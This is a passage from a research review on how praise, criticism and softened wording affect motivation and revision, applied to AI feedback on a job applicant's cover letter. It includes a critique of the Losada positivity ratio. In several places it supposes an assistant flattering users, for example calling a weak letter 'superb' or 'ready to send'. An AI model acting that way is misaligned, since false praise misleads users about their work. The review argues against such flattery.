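The evidence for praise is more favourable when researchers measure motivation. In a common test of intrinsic motivation, researchers give people a puzzle, comment on how they did, and then leave them free to do what they like. They assume that people who carry on with the puzzle for longer enjoy it more for its own sake. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) covers 128 studies and reports that positive feedback increased both this free-choice behaviour (d = 0.33) and people's stated interest (d = 0.31). Rewards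 for completing a task reduced free-choice behaviour (d = −0.36), so not every pleasant consequence increases motivation.

Criticism has a meta-analysis of its own, which pools 78 experiments from 1972 to 2016. The experimenters gave people invented verdicts on their performance, assigned at random, and then measured their intrinsic motivation. The results depend heavily on what the researchers compared criticism with. (Hedges' g is a version of d corrected for small samples.)

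| Criticism compared with | Intrinsic motivation (g) | Perceived competence (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | −0.36 (100 samples) | −1.00 (36 samples) |
| Neutral feedback or none | −0.06, not significant (45 samples) | −0.51, not significant (8 samples) |

Of the 45 samples in the lower row, 10 compared criticism with neutral feedback, such as "let's move on to the next one", and 35 compared it with no feedback. The researchers merged the two groups because their results didn't differ significantly. On these figures, motivation is 0.36 lower after criticism than after praise. About 0.3 of that gap comes from praise raising motivation, roughly the increase the 1999 review reports, and only 0.06 from criticism lowering it. If an assistant stops flattering users and becomes neutral, they may lose the boost from praise. If it then adds criticism, the average further loss may be small.

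The results were less reassuring in seven experimental samples that measured motivation before and after the feedback. Motivation fell by 0.44 after criticism and didn't change significantly after neutral feedback or none. Seven samples are too few to overturn the result from 45, and they may be unusual, but measuring motivation before and after is the more direct way to detect a decline.

People were more motivated by criticism that came with directions for improvement than by criticism that didn't. This is stronger evidence than most moderator results because the same experiments compared both kinds, though there were only seven samples. In another six samples, criticism with directions did slightly better on average than positive feedback. An assistant that tells the applicant to move the open day to the top may therefore reduce her enthusiasm less than one that only tells her the letter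 is weak.

Criticism that included some praise was also associated with higher motivation than plain criticism, when each was compared with neutral feedback or no feedback. This resembles the difference between the honest reply that commends the open day and the neutral reply that doesn't. However, the result appeared only under the fixed-effect model, and it comes from comparing different experiments.

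Motivation to continue matters for an assistant that depends on people coming back, but it differs from acting on a comment. Someone may keep enjoying a puzzle without changing how she solves it, and a job applicant may dislike rewriting her cover letter but do it anyway because she wants the job.

### Feedback from software and language models

Most of this research is old. Half of the effects that Wisniewski and colleagues collected came from studies published in 1985 or earlier, when feedback came from people or from computers that could do little more than mark an answer right or wrong. Even so, feedback from a computer had a larger average effect in Kluger and DeNisi's review (0.41) than other feedback (0.23). In the experiments on motivation, by contrast, criticism in writing, on a recording or on a screen lowered motivation relative to neutral feedback or none, while criticism in person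 raised it slightly. The researchers suggested that a critic's presence may convey care. If so, criticism from an AI assistant may help users improve their work but discourage them more than a teacher's would.

Newer meta-analyses show that automated comments can improve writing. *Automated feedback and writing* (2023) found an average benefit of g = 0.55 across 20 studies with 2,828 participants. The estimate rises to 0.77 if the analysis does not account for how well the students wrote beforehand, so initial differences between the groups can inflate such results. A more recent meta-analysis of 43 studies of AI feedback on English writing in higher education found an average benefit of 0.58, with larger gains when teachers also gave feedback.

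*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in learning performance between AI and human feedback. The estimated difference was 0.25 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That interval is compatible with anything from a small advantage for human feedback to a medium one for AI.

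None of these averages separates praise from correction. They show that software can give useful feedback, which makes it more reasonable to apply the older findings about information to AI. Language models also seem able to supply the kind of information that helped most in the older studies. Dai and colleagues compared feedback from GPT-4 and instructors on 103 student project proposals. GPT-4 commented on the students' process in 97% of cases, compared with 80% for the instructors (reported in Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*).

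Randomised trials of language-model feedback also show how much people's opinion of feedback can differ from its effect on their work. In a trial by Meyer and colleagues, which Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise, 459 secondary school students wrote an essay in English as a foreign language and then revised it, either with comments from GPT-3.5 or with only a general instruction to revise. The students rated the comments as much more useful than the instruction (d = 1.19) and felt more motivated to do future writing tasks (d = 0.36). Their revised essays were only slightly better (d = 0.19), and their next essays, on a new topic, were not significantly better (d = 0.13). If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who got comments would have given the higher usefulness rating about 80% of the time, but written the better revision only about 55% of the time.

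In a trial by Zhou and colleagues with 257 programming students, GPT-4's explanations of error messages led to slightly higher scores and less fruitless repetition. Almost all of these benefits disappeared on tasks where the researchers turned the explanations off. The students had evidently used the feedback but learned little from it that lasted. That might be enough for someone who wants one good cover letter, but it would be less satisfactory to a teacher.

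### Removing the praise and keeping the corrections

A study could settle this question by giving two groups the same corrections, adding unwarranted praise for one group, and counting the changes each group makes. The large meta-analyses include few such studies. They mostly compare feedback with no feedback, and they record whether praise was present but not whether the work deserved it. In the motivation experiments, some of the praise was certainly undeserved because the experimenters assigned verdicts at random. But participants had no reason to doubt it, unlike people who have seen an assistant praise everything they write.

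The usual outcome in these meta-analyses is performance, which is a poor guide to whether people act on feedback. One writer might carry out eight trivial suggestions and another two important ones, and their drafts could improve equally. A third might follow every suggestion and end up with a worse draft because the suggestions were bad. Experiments also tend to keep everyone working, whereas someone using AI feedback can stop at any time. Meyer and colleagues asked both of their groups to revise, so their trial can't show whether comments make people more likely to revise at all.

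With those reservations, the performance studies give developers little reason to keep flattery as a way to improve users' work. Feedback with praise did no better than feedback without it, more informative feedback did better than less informative feedback, and bad news was not harmful in itself. If an assistant drops "superb" but still explains what to do about the open day, the applicant's letter should be at least as good as before, and better if the compliment had taken the place of that explanation. She may be less eager to write the next letter, though. In the motivation studies, the benefit of positive feedback was about a third of a standard deviation. Those studies suggest that clear directions, and perhaps some praise for what she did well, would restore part of it.

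## Experiments on how people word criticism

The large meta-analyses include few comparisons of identical corrections with and without undeserved praise, but Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik (2020) made one in a small experiment, *Sandwich feedback*. They gave 91 university students 12 maths problems from the secondary-school curriculum, then randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group read corrections of their methods and solutions on a computer. Another read the same corrections in a "feedback sandwich", between two general compliments unrelated to how the student had done. The third got no feedback. Everyone then had ten minutes to prepare for a second set of similar problems. The sandwich group spent more time preparing and solved more of the new problems than either of the other groups.

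This result favours keeping the praise, and it is based on what students did, so developers who want to remove flattery should take it seriously. But with about 30 students in each group, an estimated d could easily be off by half a standard deviation in either direction. The experiment was also a single exercise, so students had little chance to learn that the computer complimented everyone. And the compliments left the corrections intact, so no student was told that a wrong answer was right, whereas an applicant who is told that her weak cover letter is "ready to send" gets a false verdict along with the compliment.

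The compliments in the sandwich were empty praise, which could accompany any piece of work ("You're doing a great job"). In specific warranted praise, the critic names something the person did well, such as the open day in the applicant's letter. In assurance, the critic tells the person that the standard is high and that the critic believes they can meet it with their next attempt. People often group all three as encouragement, but a critic can offer any one of them without the others.

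### Praise before and after criticism

Medical students seem to overrate the feedback sandwich, which puts criticism between two pieces of praise. Parkes and colleagues (2013) studied comments that third-year students wrote on one another's patient notes. According to the newsletter Voohy on Leadership, students in a first, 20-person study thought sandwiches were more useful than comments with praise at one end or none. What the praise was about didn't seem to matter to them. The researchers then looked at feedback to 350 students over five years, and found that receiving a sandwich on one assignment did not predict performance on the next. This second study used whatever feedback students happened to get, so it could have missed a benefit if weaker students got more sandwiches.

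Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, tested the order of praise and correction on eight undergraduates. The students folded brochures, stuffed envelopes, collated packets and filed timesheets in five-minute sessions, and each student received a different kind of feedback on each task. Every sequence contained one correction, one specific compliment, such as a remark about keeping the brochures in a neat pile, and one general compliment ("You are doing a wonderful job"). Four students heard the feedback right after a session, and four heard it just before they next did the same task. The figures are average changes in working speed from each student's speed before the feedback began.

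| Sequence | Feedback after the session | Feedback before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, praise, praise | +3.4% | −1.9% |
| Praise, correction, praise (the sandwich) | −1.1% | −9.4% |
| Praise, praise, correction | −14.2% | −19.8% |
| No feedback | −17.8% | +6.8% |

Of the three sequences, the one that began with the correction had the best average in both groups. Henley and DiGennaro Reed suggest that people may attend most to whatever comes first. However, each average comes from only four students. When the correction came first and the feedback followed the session, one student sped up by 28% and another slowed down by 32%. Each student also did a different task under each kind of feedback, so a difference between envelopes and brochures could look like a difference between sequences. The comments were about quality, but the researchers measured speed, and a student who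 took more care might well slow down. At most, the experiment gives a reason to put the correction early. It can't show whether to drop the praise, because every sequence included the same two compliments.

Research on online critiques of creative work gives some support to positive wording. Nguyen and colleagues (2017) reported that positive language and anonymous critics improved both how people received critiques and the work they produced afterwards. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) briefly review the field in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* and write that phrases such as "good job" make critiques seem more helpful and improve writers' emotional reactions. Wu and Bailey studied whether praise should come before or after criticism, mainly by looking at whether people accept the feedback. When Yang and colleagues added an AI-written positive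 summary to harsh comments, writers accepted the criticism more readily but did not put significantly more effort into revising.

Inflated praise can also change which tasks people choose. In an experiment by Brummelman and colleagues (2014), 240 children copied a painting and then read a note they believed was from a professional painter. The note called their drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or offered no praise. The children then chose easy or difficult pictures to copy next. Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem less likely to choose difficult pictures, and had the opposite effect on children with high self-esteem. The same research found that adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. The experiment measured a real choice, but nobody had criticised the children's drawings, so it can't show whether inflated praise makes people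 less willing to correct mistakes. The results do suggest that an assistant could do harm by giving the most lavish praise to the users who seem least confident.

### High standards and assurance

Teachers sometimes overpraise mediocre work to protect a pupil's self-esteem or, when the pupil belongs to a racial minority, to show that they aren't prejudiced. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) argues that this can backfire, because a pupil who suspects that a teacher expects little of her may take easy praise as confirmation. It argues that mistrust of the critic keeps pupils from using criticism, and that praise doesn't remove this mistrust.

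Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross tested this idea in 1999 with Black and White undergraduates, who wrote essays by hand for a White reviewer. The researchers attached each student's photograph to the essay so that students knew the reviewer could see their race (Glessmer, 2023, *Currently reading Cohen, Steele & Ross (1999) “The mentor’s dilemma”*). A week later, the students received detailed and largely negative comments. Some received only the criticism, while others also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style. A third group received wise feedback, which combined the criticism with a statement that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them.

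After plain criticism, Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer was biased, according to the online summary *Cohen, Steele, & Ross, 1999*. Adding praise narrowed that difference, and wise feedback, which combines criticism with a statement of high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them, removed it. Wise feedback also raised Black students' stated motivation, whereas praise did not improve their reactions over plain criticism. White students reacted much the same to all the versions. In a second experiment, stating high standards without the assurance did not close the gap in motivation. Another study by Cohen found that the assurance without the standards didn't help either. Yeager and colleagues suggest this is because telling someone only that she can do better may imply that she can rise from terrible to mediocre.

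These results all concern what students thought of the reviewer and how motivated they said they were, but Yeager and colleagues counted revisions. In their first experiment, 44 American pupils aged 12 and 13, half of them African American and half White, wrote essays about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, commented on the drafts as they normally would. The researchers then attached a handwritten note from the teacher. In one version, the teacher's stated reason for giving the comments was "because I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the other, it was "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers had written both kinds of note in advance and didn't know which pupil got which. Pupils had about a week to hand in a new draft if they wanted to.

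| Share of pupils who revised | Ordinary note | Wise feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African American pupils | 27% | 64% |
| White pupils | 64% | 82% |

Each percentage is based on 11 pupils, so the apparent effect of the wise note amounts to four more African American pupils and two more White pupils revising. Overall, 16 of 22 pupils revised after the wise note and 10 of 22 after the ordinary one, a difference of 27 percentage points. A simple 95% confidence interval from those raw counts runs from about −1 to 55 points. The difference became statistically significant once Yeager and colleagues adjusted for the pupils' sex, teacher and first-draft score. The adjustment also widened the gap for African American pupils, from 64% against 27% to 71% against 17%. The exact size of the effect deserves little weight because it changes this much with the method of analysis.

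The experiment doesn't establish that the wise note helps African American pupils more than White pupils. Yeager and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for African American pupils, but the difference between the two groups' effects was far from significant. Trust in the school may matter more than race. The researchers had measured it beforehand by surveying pupils several times about how fairly the school treated them. Among African American pupils with low trust, the revision rate estimated by their model was 0% after the ordinary note and 82% after the wise one. Among those with high trust, it was 33% after either note. The researchers called these estimates preliminary because they had so few pupils.

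A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new pupils but required them to revise their essays, and 35 handed in a revision. Teachers, who didn't know which note each pupil had received, marked the new drafts out of 15. Pupils who had received the wise note scored 1.39 points higher (d = 0.59). When independent markers graded the essays, African American pupils still gained from the note (1.93 points), but White pupils gained almost nothing (0.15).

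Pupils made an average of 4.93 of the teacher's corrections after the wise note and 2.58 after the ordinary one, and the benefit was significant for both races. This is the most direct evidence of uptake. The corrections were comparable, so something about the added sentence seems to have led pupils to use more of them. The pattern for trust also reappeared, with the note improving the essays of African American pupils with low trust but making no difference to the essays of those with high trust.

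UT Austin College of Liberal Arts describes a 2017 paper in which African American pupils who had received wise feedback had fewer discipline incidents the following year and were more likely to enrol in college several years later. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) says the underlying experiment was a pilot with 88 seventh-graders in social studies, the same number as in the two essay experiments combined. If these are the same children, the later outcomes are a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

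*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect elsewhere. Researchers randomly gave 94 undergraduates either a wise message or a control message and did not find the earlier benefits. Students in both groups already trusted their instructors and university, and continued to. There may have been no mistrust for the message to reduce, or the original effect may have been smaller than it looked. The study can't show which explanation is right, but either one gives developers reason to expect less from wise feedback among users who already trust the source.

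Teachers can learn to give wise feedback, although its effect on students at scale is still uncertain. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier field experiments as small-scale and reports a pilot course for 36 teachers. The researchers measured the teachers' confidence and understanding of wise feedback, but not their students' revisions.

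### Praise for something in the work

Researchers have tested specific, warranted praise less directly than assurance. In Yeager and colleagues' first experiment, teachers often wrote encouraging remarks in the margins, such as "Very thoughtful paragraph", whichever note the pupil received. Only three of the 11 African American pupils with the ordinary note revised, so these remarks were evidently not enough for most of them. But the experiment had no comparison group without the remarks, so they may still have helped some of the pupils who did revise.

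Henley and DiGennaro Reed cite research by Johnson in which praise combined with specific information about performance worked better than either alone. Pearson reviewed studies of teachers' comments on writing and concluded that students are more likely to revise after specific suggestions than after vague or purely evaluative remarks. These findings support telling the applicant what makes the open day a good example, so that she can write about the museum in the same way, but they don't support calling the whole letter superb.

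A large experiment with adult writers separates positive wording from useful content more clearly. Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, recruited 900 people in Britain to write short essays inspired by a picture, and analysed the results of 847. Ten other participants graded each essay from 1 to 5. Most writers then received comments from one of these graders, without seeing the grade. In one part of the experiment, 188 writers could spend five minutes revising for another chance at a bonus, and 37.2% did. Writers who received more positive comments were neither more nor less likely to revise, and concrete comments didn't make revision more likely either.

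More concrete comments did go with better revisions. New graders marked both revised and unrevised essays, giving the revised ones an average of 3.27, compared with 3.09 for the original versions. Among people who revised, comments that were one standard deviation more concrete went with a further gain of 0.11 points. Benoît and colleagues did not assign concrete or positive comments at random, and better writers may attract different comments. All of these writers had also received feedback, so part of the improvement may come from having five more minutes. Still, the results suggest that whether people revise and how well they revise depend on different things.

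Positive wording was associated with another kind of action, entering a competition. Benoît and colleagues let 377 other writers choose between a lottery with a 30% chance of a £4 bonus and a competition that paid the same bonus to the top three essays in a group of ten. Among writers who expected the same grade, those whose comments were one standard deviation more positive were about 10 percentage points more likely to compete. The researchers suggest that kind words may motivate people beyond what they learn about their work. Kind comments might therefore encourage the applicant to send her letter without making her more likely to rewrite it.

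### What softening can hide

A critic can also make a comment gentler without adding encouragement. Hyland and Hyland (2001) analysed two teachers' written comments on the work of students learning English. According to the summary by Zapata, Tzirides and colleagues in *A Systemic Functional Linguistics Discourse Analysis of Learner-Centered, Generative AI Feedback*, the teachers often used praise to soften criticism. They also hedged with words like "might" and "could", turned criticisms into questions, and presented them as personal opinions ("I think"). Hyland and Hyland found that students sometimes misunderstood comments because the wording was so indirect, though a study of two teachers can't show how common such misunderstandings are.

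Suppose a reviewer thinks the applicant's letter isn't ready because it doesn't mention the museum. To be kind, he writes, "This reads really well, and I wonder if you might want to say a little more about the museum?"

| Words | What the reviewer means by them | What the applicant may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "This reads really well" | Some kindness before the criticism | The letter is good enough |
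| "I wonder if" | A less official tone | This is one person's passing thought |
| "you might want to" | Respect for her choice | The change is optional |
| "a little more" | A gentle way to raise the fault | She has already covered the museum |
| The question mark | An invitation to discuss it | She can answer "no" |

A careful reader might work out the reviewer's verdict. Another might send the letter unchanged, or add "your wonderful museum" to the last line. A study that recorded whether people carried out suggestions would count that addition as uptake, even though the letter would still have the same fault. A clearer version can still be polite: "The open day is a strong example. The letter isn't ready, because it doesn't mention the museum. You could add two sentences on why you want to work there." The word "could" leaves the applicant free to choose a remedy, but the fault is stated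 plainly.

People who soften criticism may not realise how much of their message is lost. In *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*, Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018) report six studies with 1,883 participants in which managers overestimated how accurately employees understood their feedback. The studies used real appraisals in an organisation and role plays with business students, undergraduates and people online. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers state that the illusion was stronger when the feedback was negative. To guard against publication bias, they also ran an analysis that included 11 of their unpublished studies and found an average effect size of d = 0.43.

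The managers were clearer when they had a reason to try, so at least some of their vagueness came from a lack of care rather than inability. Advisory Board (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers warned some managers that employees probably wouldn't see the evaluation as they did. These managers gave much more accurate feedback, and the gap between their view and the employees' disappeared. *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it* describes another experiment, in which managers communicated more accurately when they could earn $10 if the employee correctly guessed their rating. Both experiments measured whether employees understood the evaluation, not whether they acted on it.

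Benoît and colleagues also found that graders softened their criticism, but the writers in their study interpreted it more accurately. Some graders knew that the writer would read their comments, while others wrote confidentially. For essays graded 1 or 2, a language model rated the tone of the confidential comments at about −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the tone of the comments meant for the writer at about 0. After reading the comments, writers still generally adjusted their expectations toward the grade, which was hidden from them.

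One grader in the experiment gave an essay a 3 but began the comment by calling it "a good attempt" and ended by calling it enjoyable. The essay's writer did not take the kind words at face value. After reading the comment, the writer raised the average grade they expected from 2 to 2.3, a sensible response to one grader's 3 when nine other people's grades also counted.

The two sets of results can both be right. Readers may usually work out whether a comment is good or bad news, while managers still overestimate how much employees understand. Benoît and colleagues also studied ordinary people writing to strangers, and most adults have years of practice in reading that kind of politeness. An AI assistant may soften criticism more than people do, or more in some replies than in others, and its users would have to learn how much to allow for the softening. Until they do, "might want to" could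 refer to anything from a matter of taste to a serious fault.

### Whether people would believe an assistant

In Prochazka and colleagues' experiment, students worked harder when a computer gave them compliments that had nothing to do with their work. An assistant could probably produce the same effect once. It is harder to predict whether the effect would last, since people who use an assistant every day see it respond with the same warmth to good and bad drafts.

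Specific praise is easier for users to check. If an assistant calls the open day a strong example because it includes a number and a result, the applicant can reread the paragraph and judge for herself, without having to trust the assistant's motives or know what it tells other people. Specific praise is therefore the safest kind for a developer to keep, though there is little evidence that it leads to more revision.

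Assurance depends much more on who gives it. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with average grades of B and C, because they feared that others wouldn't believe the note. An A pupil with a strong draft might see little room for improvement, and pupils with a D or an F might doubt that the teacher had any reason to expect much of them. Glessmer concludes that a teacher needs reasonable evidence of a student's ability, and advises against adding a generic paragraph to everyone's feedback.

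However, the notes in the experiment gave every pupil in the wise group the same sentence, and teachers wrote them in advance without knowing who would receive them. The sentence could still seem personal because it was in the handwriting of a teacher who had taught the class for most of a year. The applicant has no such history with an assistant she is using for the first time. If she knows that it writes "I know you can reach this standard" to everyone, she learns nothing about herself from it.

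The assurance would also address a different doubt if it came from an AI. Cohen, Steele and Ross were trying to overcome a suspicion that the critic was prejudiced, and in Yeager and colleagues' experiments the wise note most helped African American pupils who thought the school unfair. Someone who distrusts an assistant may instead suspect that it flatters everybody, and could take a confident statement about her potential as more flattery. Other users may not feel judged by software at all, and would then need less reassurance than a pupil facing a teacher.

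Students' opinions of AI comments suggest that relevance could partly make up for the lack of a human relationship. Zapata and colleagues describe research in which graduate students preferred classmates' comments to those from an early GPT-3 system, and said that human warmth helped keep them motivated. The developers then moved to GPT-4 and gave the system a large collection of students' and instructors' writing from the programme. Students rated the new comments as more relevant and precise, and some began to describe the system as a collaborator. These opinions don't show whether students revised more. Both the model and its material had changed, so it's also unclear which change led to the better ratings.

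An assistant's assurance would probably be most believable if it were based on the draft itself. It could write, "Employers expect a specific reason for applying. You were specific about the open day, so you can do the same for the museum." This gives the applicant both the standard and a reason to think she can meet it. None of the wise-feedback experiments tested a message like this from an AI system. An honest assistant would have to omit the assurance when the draft didn't support it, and a regular user who had come to expect it might find its absence more discouraging than any criticism.

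## The claim that there is a right ratio of praise to criticism

Advice to managers and teachers often specifies a ratio of praise to criticism. Education Week (2017) recommended five positive comments for every negative one and attributed the figure to a University of Michigan study of business teams. Forrester's *Give Your Colleagues Three Compliments For Every Criticism* put the minimum for high-performing teams at 2.9013, and Tasmania's Department of Education told teachers that a languishing relationship begins to flourish at that same ratio. All three recommendations trace back to one set of recorded meetings. If such a ratio held for AI feedback, an assistant that stopped flattering people might fall below it, and their work might suffer.

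### Sixty business teams

In the 1990s, Marcial Losada ran a laboratory at the computer services company EDS, where 60 business teams of eight people held meetings in front of one-way mirrors. According to O'Reilly's *Positive Communication*, a chapter of a management book, these were top-management teams doing their annual planning and budgeting. Observers behind the mirrors coded what people said. According to IIDM Global, a remark was positive if the speaker showed support, encouragement or appreciation, and negative if the speaker showed disapproval, sarcasm or cynicism. National Mortgage News' *Positivity and High Performance* gives "that is a good idea" as a positive example and "this is not what I expected; I am disappointed" as a negative one.

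Losada also graded the teams on productivity, customer satisfaction and other people's ratings of the managers. In 2004 he and Emily Heaphy published the average ratios. The 15 high-performing teams made 5.614 positive remarks for every negative one. Medium-performing teams made 1.855, and low-performing teams made 0.363, or nearly three negative remarks for every positive one. The managers' "five to one" is the high-performing teams' ratio, rounded down.

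These ratios describe the mood of a meeting more than the feedback. A sarcastic aside and a careful objection to the budget both counted as negative. Nobody assigned teams to be more or less positive, so the successful teams may have been more positive because their business was going well. Later research on teams reports more data but has the same limitation. In *Understanding positivity within dynamic team interactions*, Lehmann-Willenbrock, Chiu and colleagues analysed 43,139 utterances from 43 teams and found that managers gave higher performance ratings to teams that were positive more often. This correlation doesn't establish a target ratio.

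### From heated fluids to 2.9013

The more precise number comes from a 2005 paper in which Losada and the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson claimed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish otherwise. They applied the lower limit to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Advice to give three compliments for every criticism takes this threshold for emotions and applies it to comments.

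Fredrickson and Losada derived the threshold from equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Each line gives the rate at which one quantity changes. In Lorenz's model, X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, and r is roughly how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. Losada redefined X as the balance between asking questions and arguing for a view, Y as the balance between attention to others and to oneself, and Z as "emotional space", by which he meant the ratio of positivity to negativity. He set r equal to a team's "connectivity", apparently the number of pairs of members whose patterns of speech were statistically linked.

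Losada and Heaphy then proposed a formula for converting connectivity into a ratio of positive to negative remarks:

ratio = (r − 1 − 16) × 3/8

| Teams | Connectivity (r) | Ratio from the formula | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 32 | 5.625 | 5.614 |
| Medium-performing | 22 | 1.875 | 1.855 |
| Low-performing | 18 | 0.375 | 0.363 |

With the usual settings of σ = 10 and b = 8/3, steady circulation in Lorenz's model becomes unstable when r reaches about 24.7368, and the behaviour becomes chaotic. Fredrickson and Losada equated chaos with flourishing and put this value into the formula, which gives (24.7368 − 17) × 3/8 = 2.9013.

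In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) checked this derivation from the beginning. Equations like Lorenz's apply only to quantities that change smoothly, without chance or outside influence, at a rate that depends only on their present values. For a meeting, this would mean that nobody's mood depends on what a colleague said ten minutes ago. Losada gave no reason to believe this, and he never published measurements of X, Y and Z over time to compare with the equations.

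He also gave no good reason for choosing Lorenz's equations over others. For instance, he argued that he should multiply X and Y because they interact, though he could have combined them in many other ways. The results were implausible too. Z was supposed to be the ratio of positive to negative remarks, which averaged 5.6 in the real high-performing teams, but in his simulation of those teams it swings between about 10 and 50.

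Losada and Heaphy's formula removes this mismatch by redefining Z, so that Z has to be converted into the ratio instead of being equal to it. The 16 in the formula is the value of Z at which they started the simulation. But a starting value doesn't determine how the Lorenz system behaves in the long run, so it shouldn't appear in a formula about long-run behaviour. The 3/8 is 1/b. The formula matches the observed ratios closely, but Brown and colleagues could find no reasoning behind it and concluded that it looked like an adjustment made afterwards to fit three data points.

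Another problem is that connectivity depends on the size of the group. If Brown and colleagues are right that Losada counted A's link to B separately from B's link to A, a team of eight can have up to 56 links, a team of five 20 and a couple two. No couple or team of five could then reach 24.7, however happy its members were.

Even if all of this were right, the threshold of 2.9013 would still be arbitrary. Lorenz took σ = 10 from Barry Saltzman, who had chosen it in 1962 purely for illustration. The same formula gives a threshold of 4.17 if σ is 16, or 5.15 if σ stays at 10 but the simulation starts at 10 instead of 16. The upper limit of 11.6346 is also mistaken, because chaos in the Lorenz system doesn't end at the corresponding value of r.

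### The reply, the correction and the other five to one

Fredrickson (2013) said in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* that she lacked the expertise to defend the mathematics, and Losada chose not to reply. Fredrickson kept a looser claim, "higher is better, within bounds", and pointed to the data in the 2005 paper, in which two groups of students reported their emotions every day for 28 days. In the group of 87, students with flourishing mental health had an average ratio of 3.2, compared with 2.3 for the others. In the group of 101, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1.

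The journal then published a correction in which Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the "modeling element" of their paper and its "model-based predictions", but not the rest. Retraction Watch's *"Positivity ratio" research now subject to an expression of concern* reports that Losada and Heaphy's 2004 paper later received an expression of concern, a formal warning that a paper may be unreliable.

The student averages fall on either side of 2.9, but two averages can't show whether there is a threshold or where it lies. In *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) used the published statistics to estimate that about 36% of the students who weren't flourishing had ratios above 2.9013. They accepted that happier people may well do better, but found no evidence of a tipping point in any of the newer studies that Fredrickson cited. In one of these, even the middle-aged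 and older adults who were languishing had ratios of about 3 or more.

The five-to-one ratio also has a separate origin in the psychologist John Gottman's research on marriage. He observed about five positive interactions for every negative one in successful marriages, and about one to one in marriages heading for divorce. SmartBrief, which recommends the ratio to schools, says that it comes from conversations about conflicts and that the positive interactions include humour, empathy and acts of kindness. These may help a marriage, but they are not feedback on anyone's work. Losada's figure describes planning meetings and Gottman's describes couples arguing, although the two figures are close enough to seem to confirm each other.

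### What happens in classrooms

The idea of a "magic" five-to-one ratio of praise to criticism in teaching dates back to at least 2000, when Stephen Flora used the phrase in an article about praise. Michigan Virtual's *Revisiting the 5 to 1 Ratio* cites a 2019 review by Sabey, Charlton and Charlton, *The 'Magic' Positive-to-Negative Interaction Ratio*, as finding no empirical support for any specific optimal ratio.

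The classroom data are still much better than Losada's. *Effects of teachers' praise-to-reprimand ratios on elementary students' on-task behaviour* (Caldarella, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of 151 American primary school classes with 2,536 pupils. Observers visited each class about 16 times, for 20 minutes per visit, at a time of day when the teacher found behaviour hardest to manage. They counted praise and reprimands, and every 30 seconds they noted which groups of pupils were on task. A group was on task if everyone in it was working on the activity, paying attention, asking for help properly or waiting quietly.

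To avoid dividing by zero when a teacher gave no reprimands, the researchers measured praise as a share of the total:

share = praise / (praise + reprimands)

Measured as a share of all praise and criticism, a one-to-one ratio of praise to criticism is 0.5, three to one is 0.75 and five to one is 0.83. A threshold would have appeared as a flat line followed by a steep rise. Caldarella and colleagues tested for a curve but found only a straight line, with time on task increasing as the share of praise rose. They caution that a larger and more varied sample might still reveal a threshold. Edutopia reports that a follow-up in middle schools also found a roughly linear improvement and no ideal ratio.

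The size of the benefit is less certain. Caldarella and colleagues estimated that time on task would rise by 29 percentage points as the share of praise went from 0 to 1. But their model also included the amounts of praise and reprimands, and a teacher can't change the ratio without changing at least one of those. Suppose a teacher who gives five praises and five reprimands per visit increases the praises to 15. The higher share adds about 7 points to the model's prediction, but the ten extra praises subtract about 3, leaving a gain of about 4. Cause and effect may also run in both directions, because a well-behaved class gives its teacher less to reprimand. The data came from a randomised trial, but the researchers randomised a whole classroom-management programme, with points and rewards, rather than the ratio itself.

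Cook, Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Impact of Increasing General Education Teachers' Ratio of Positive-to-Negative Interactions*, came closer to testing the ratio. They recruited six teachers whose classes were disruptive and had more negative than positive interactions, and randomly assigned some of them to training in the 5:1 ratio. These teachers charted their ratios and wore a device that prompted them about every five minutes to praise pupils who were behaving as expected. Their pupils became less disruptive and spent more time engaged in schoolwork than pupils in the other classes. This is better evidence that the change in teaching caused the change in behaviour, but six teachers is a very small sample. No group aimed for two or three to one, so the experiment can't show that five is the right number.

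Reprimands may be useful too. Caldarella and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Pfiffner and colleagues on eight children with behaviour problems. The children were most often on task when their teacher used both praise and reprimands, and least often when the teacher used the ordinary amount of praise and no reprimands.

None of these studies measured whether pupils acted on criticism of their work. A pupil can be on task while repeating the same mistake in every sum, or while waiting with a finished essay she has no intention of revising. Caldarella and colleagues counted "Kevin, I told you to stop throwing paper" as a reprimand but left out "No, that's not it", which is the closest of their examples to feedback on an answer. Their ratio therefore compares approval and disapproval of behaviour, and most comments an assistant makes on a cover letter would fall outside it.

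### Nine faults and one strength

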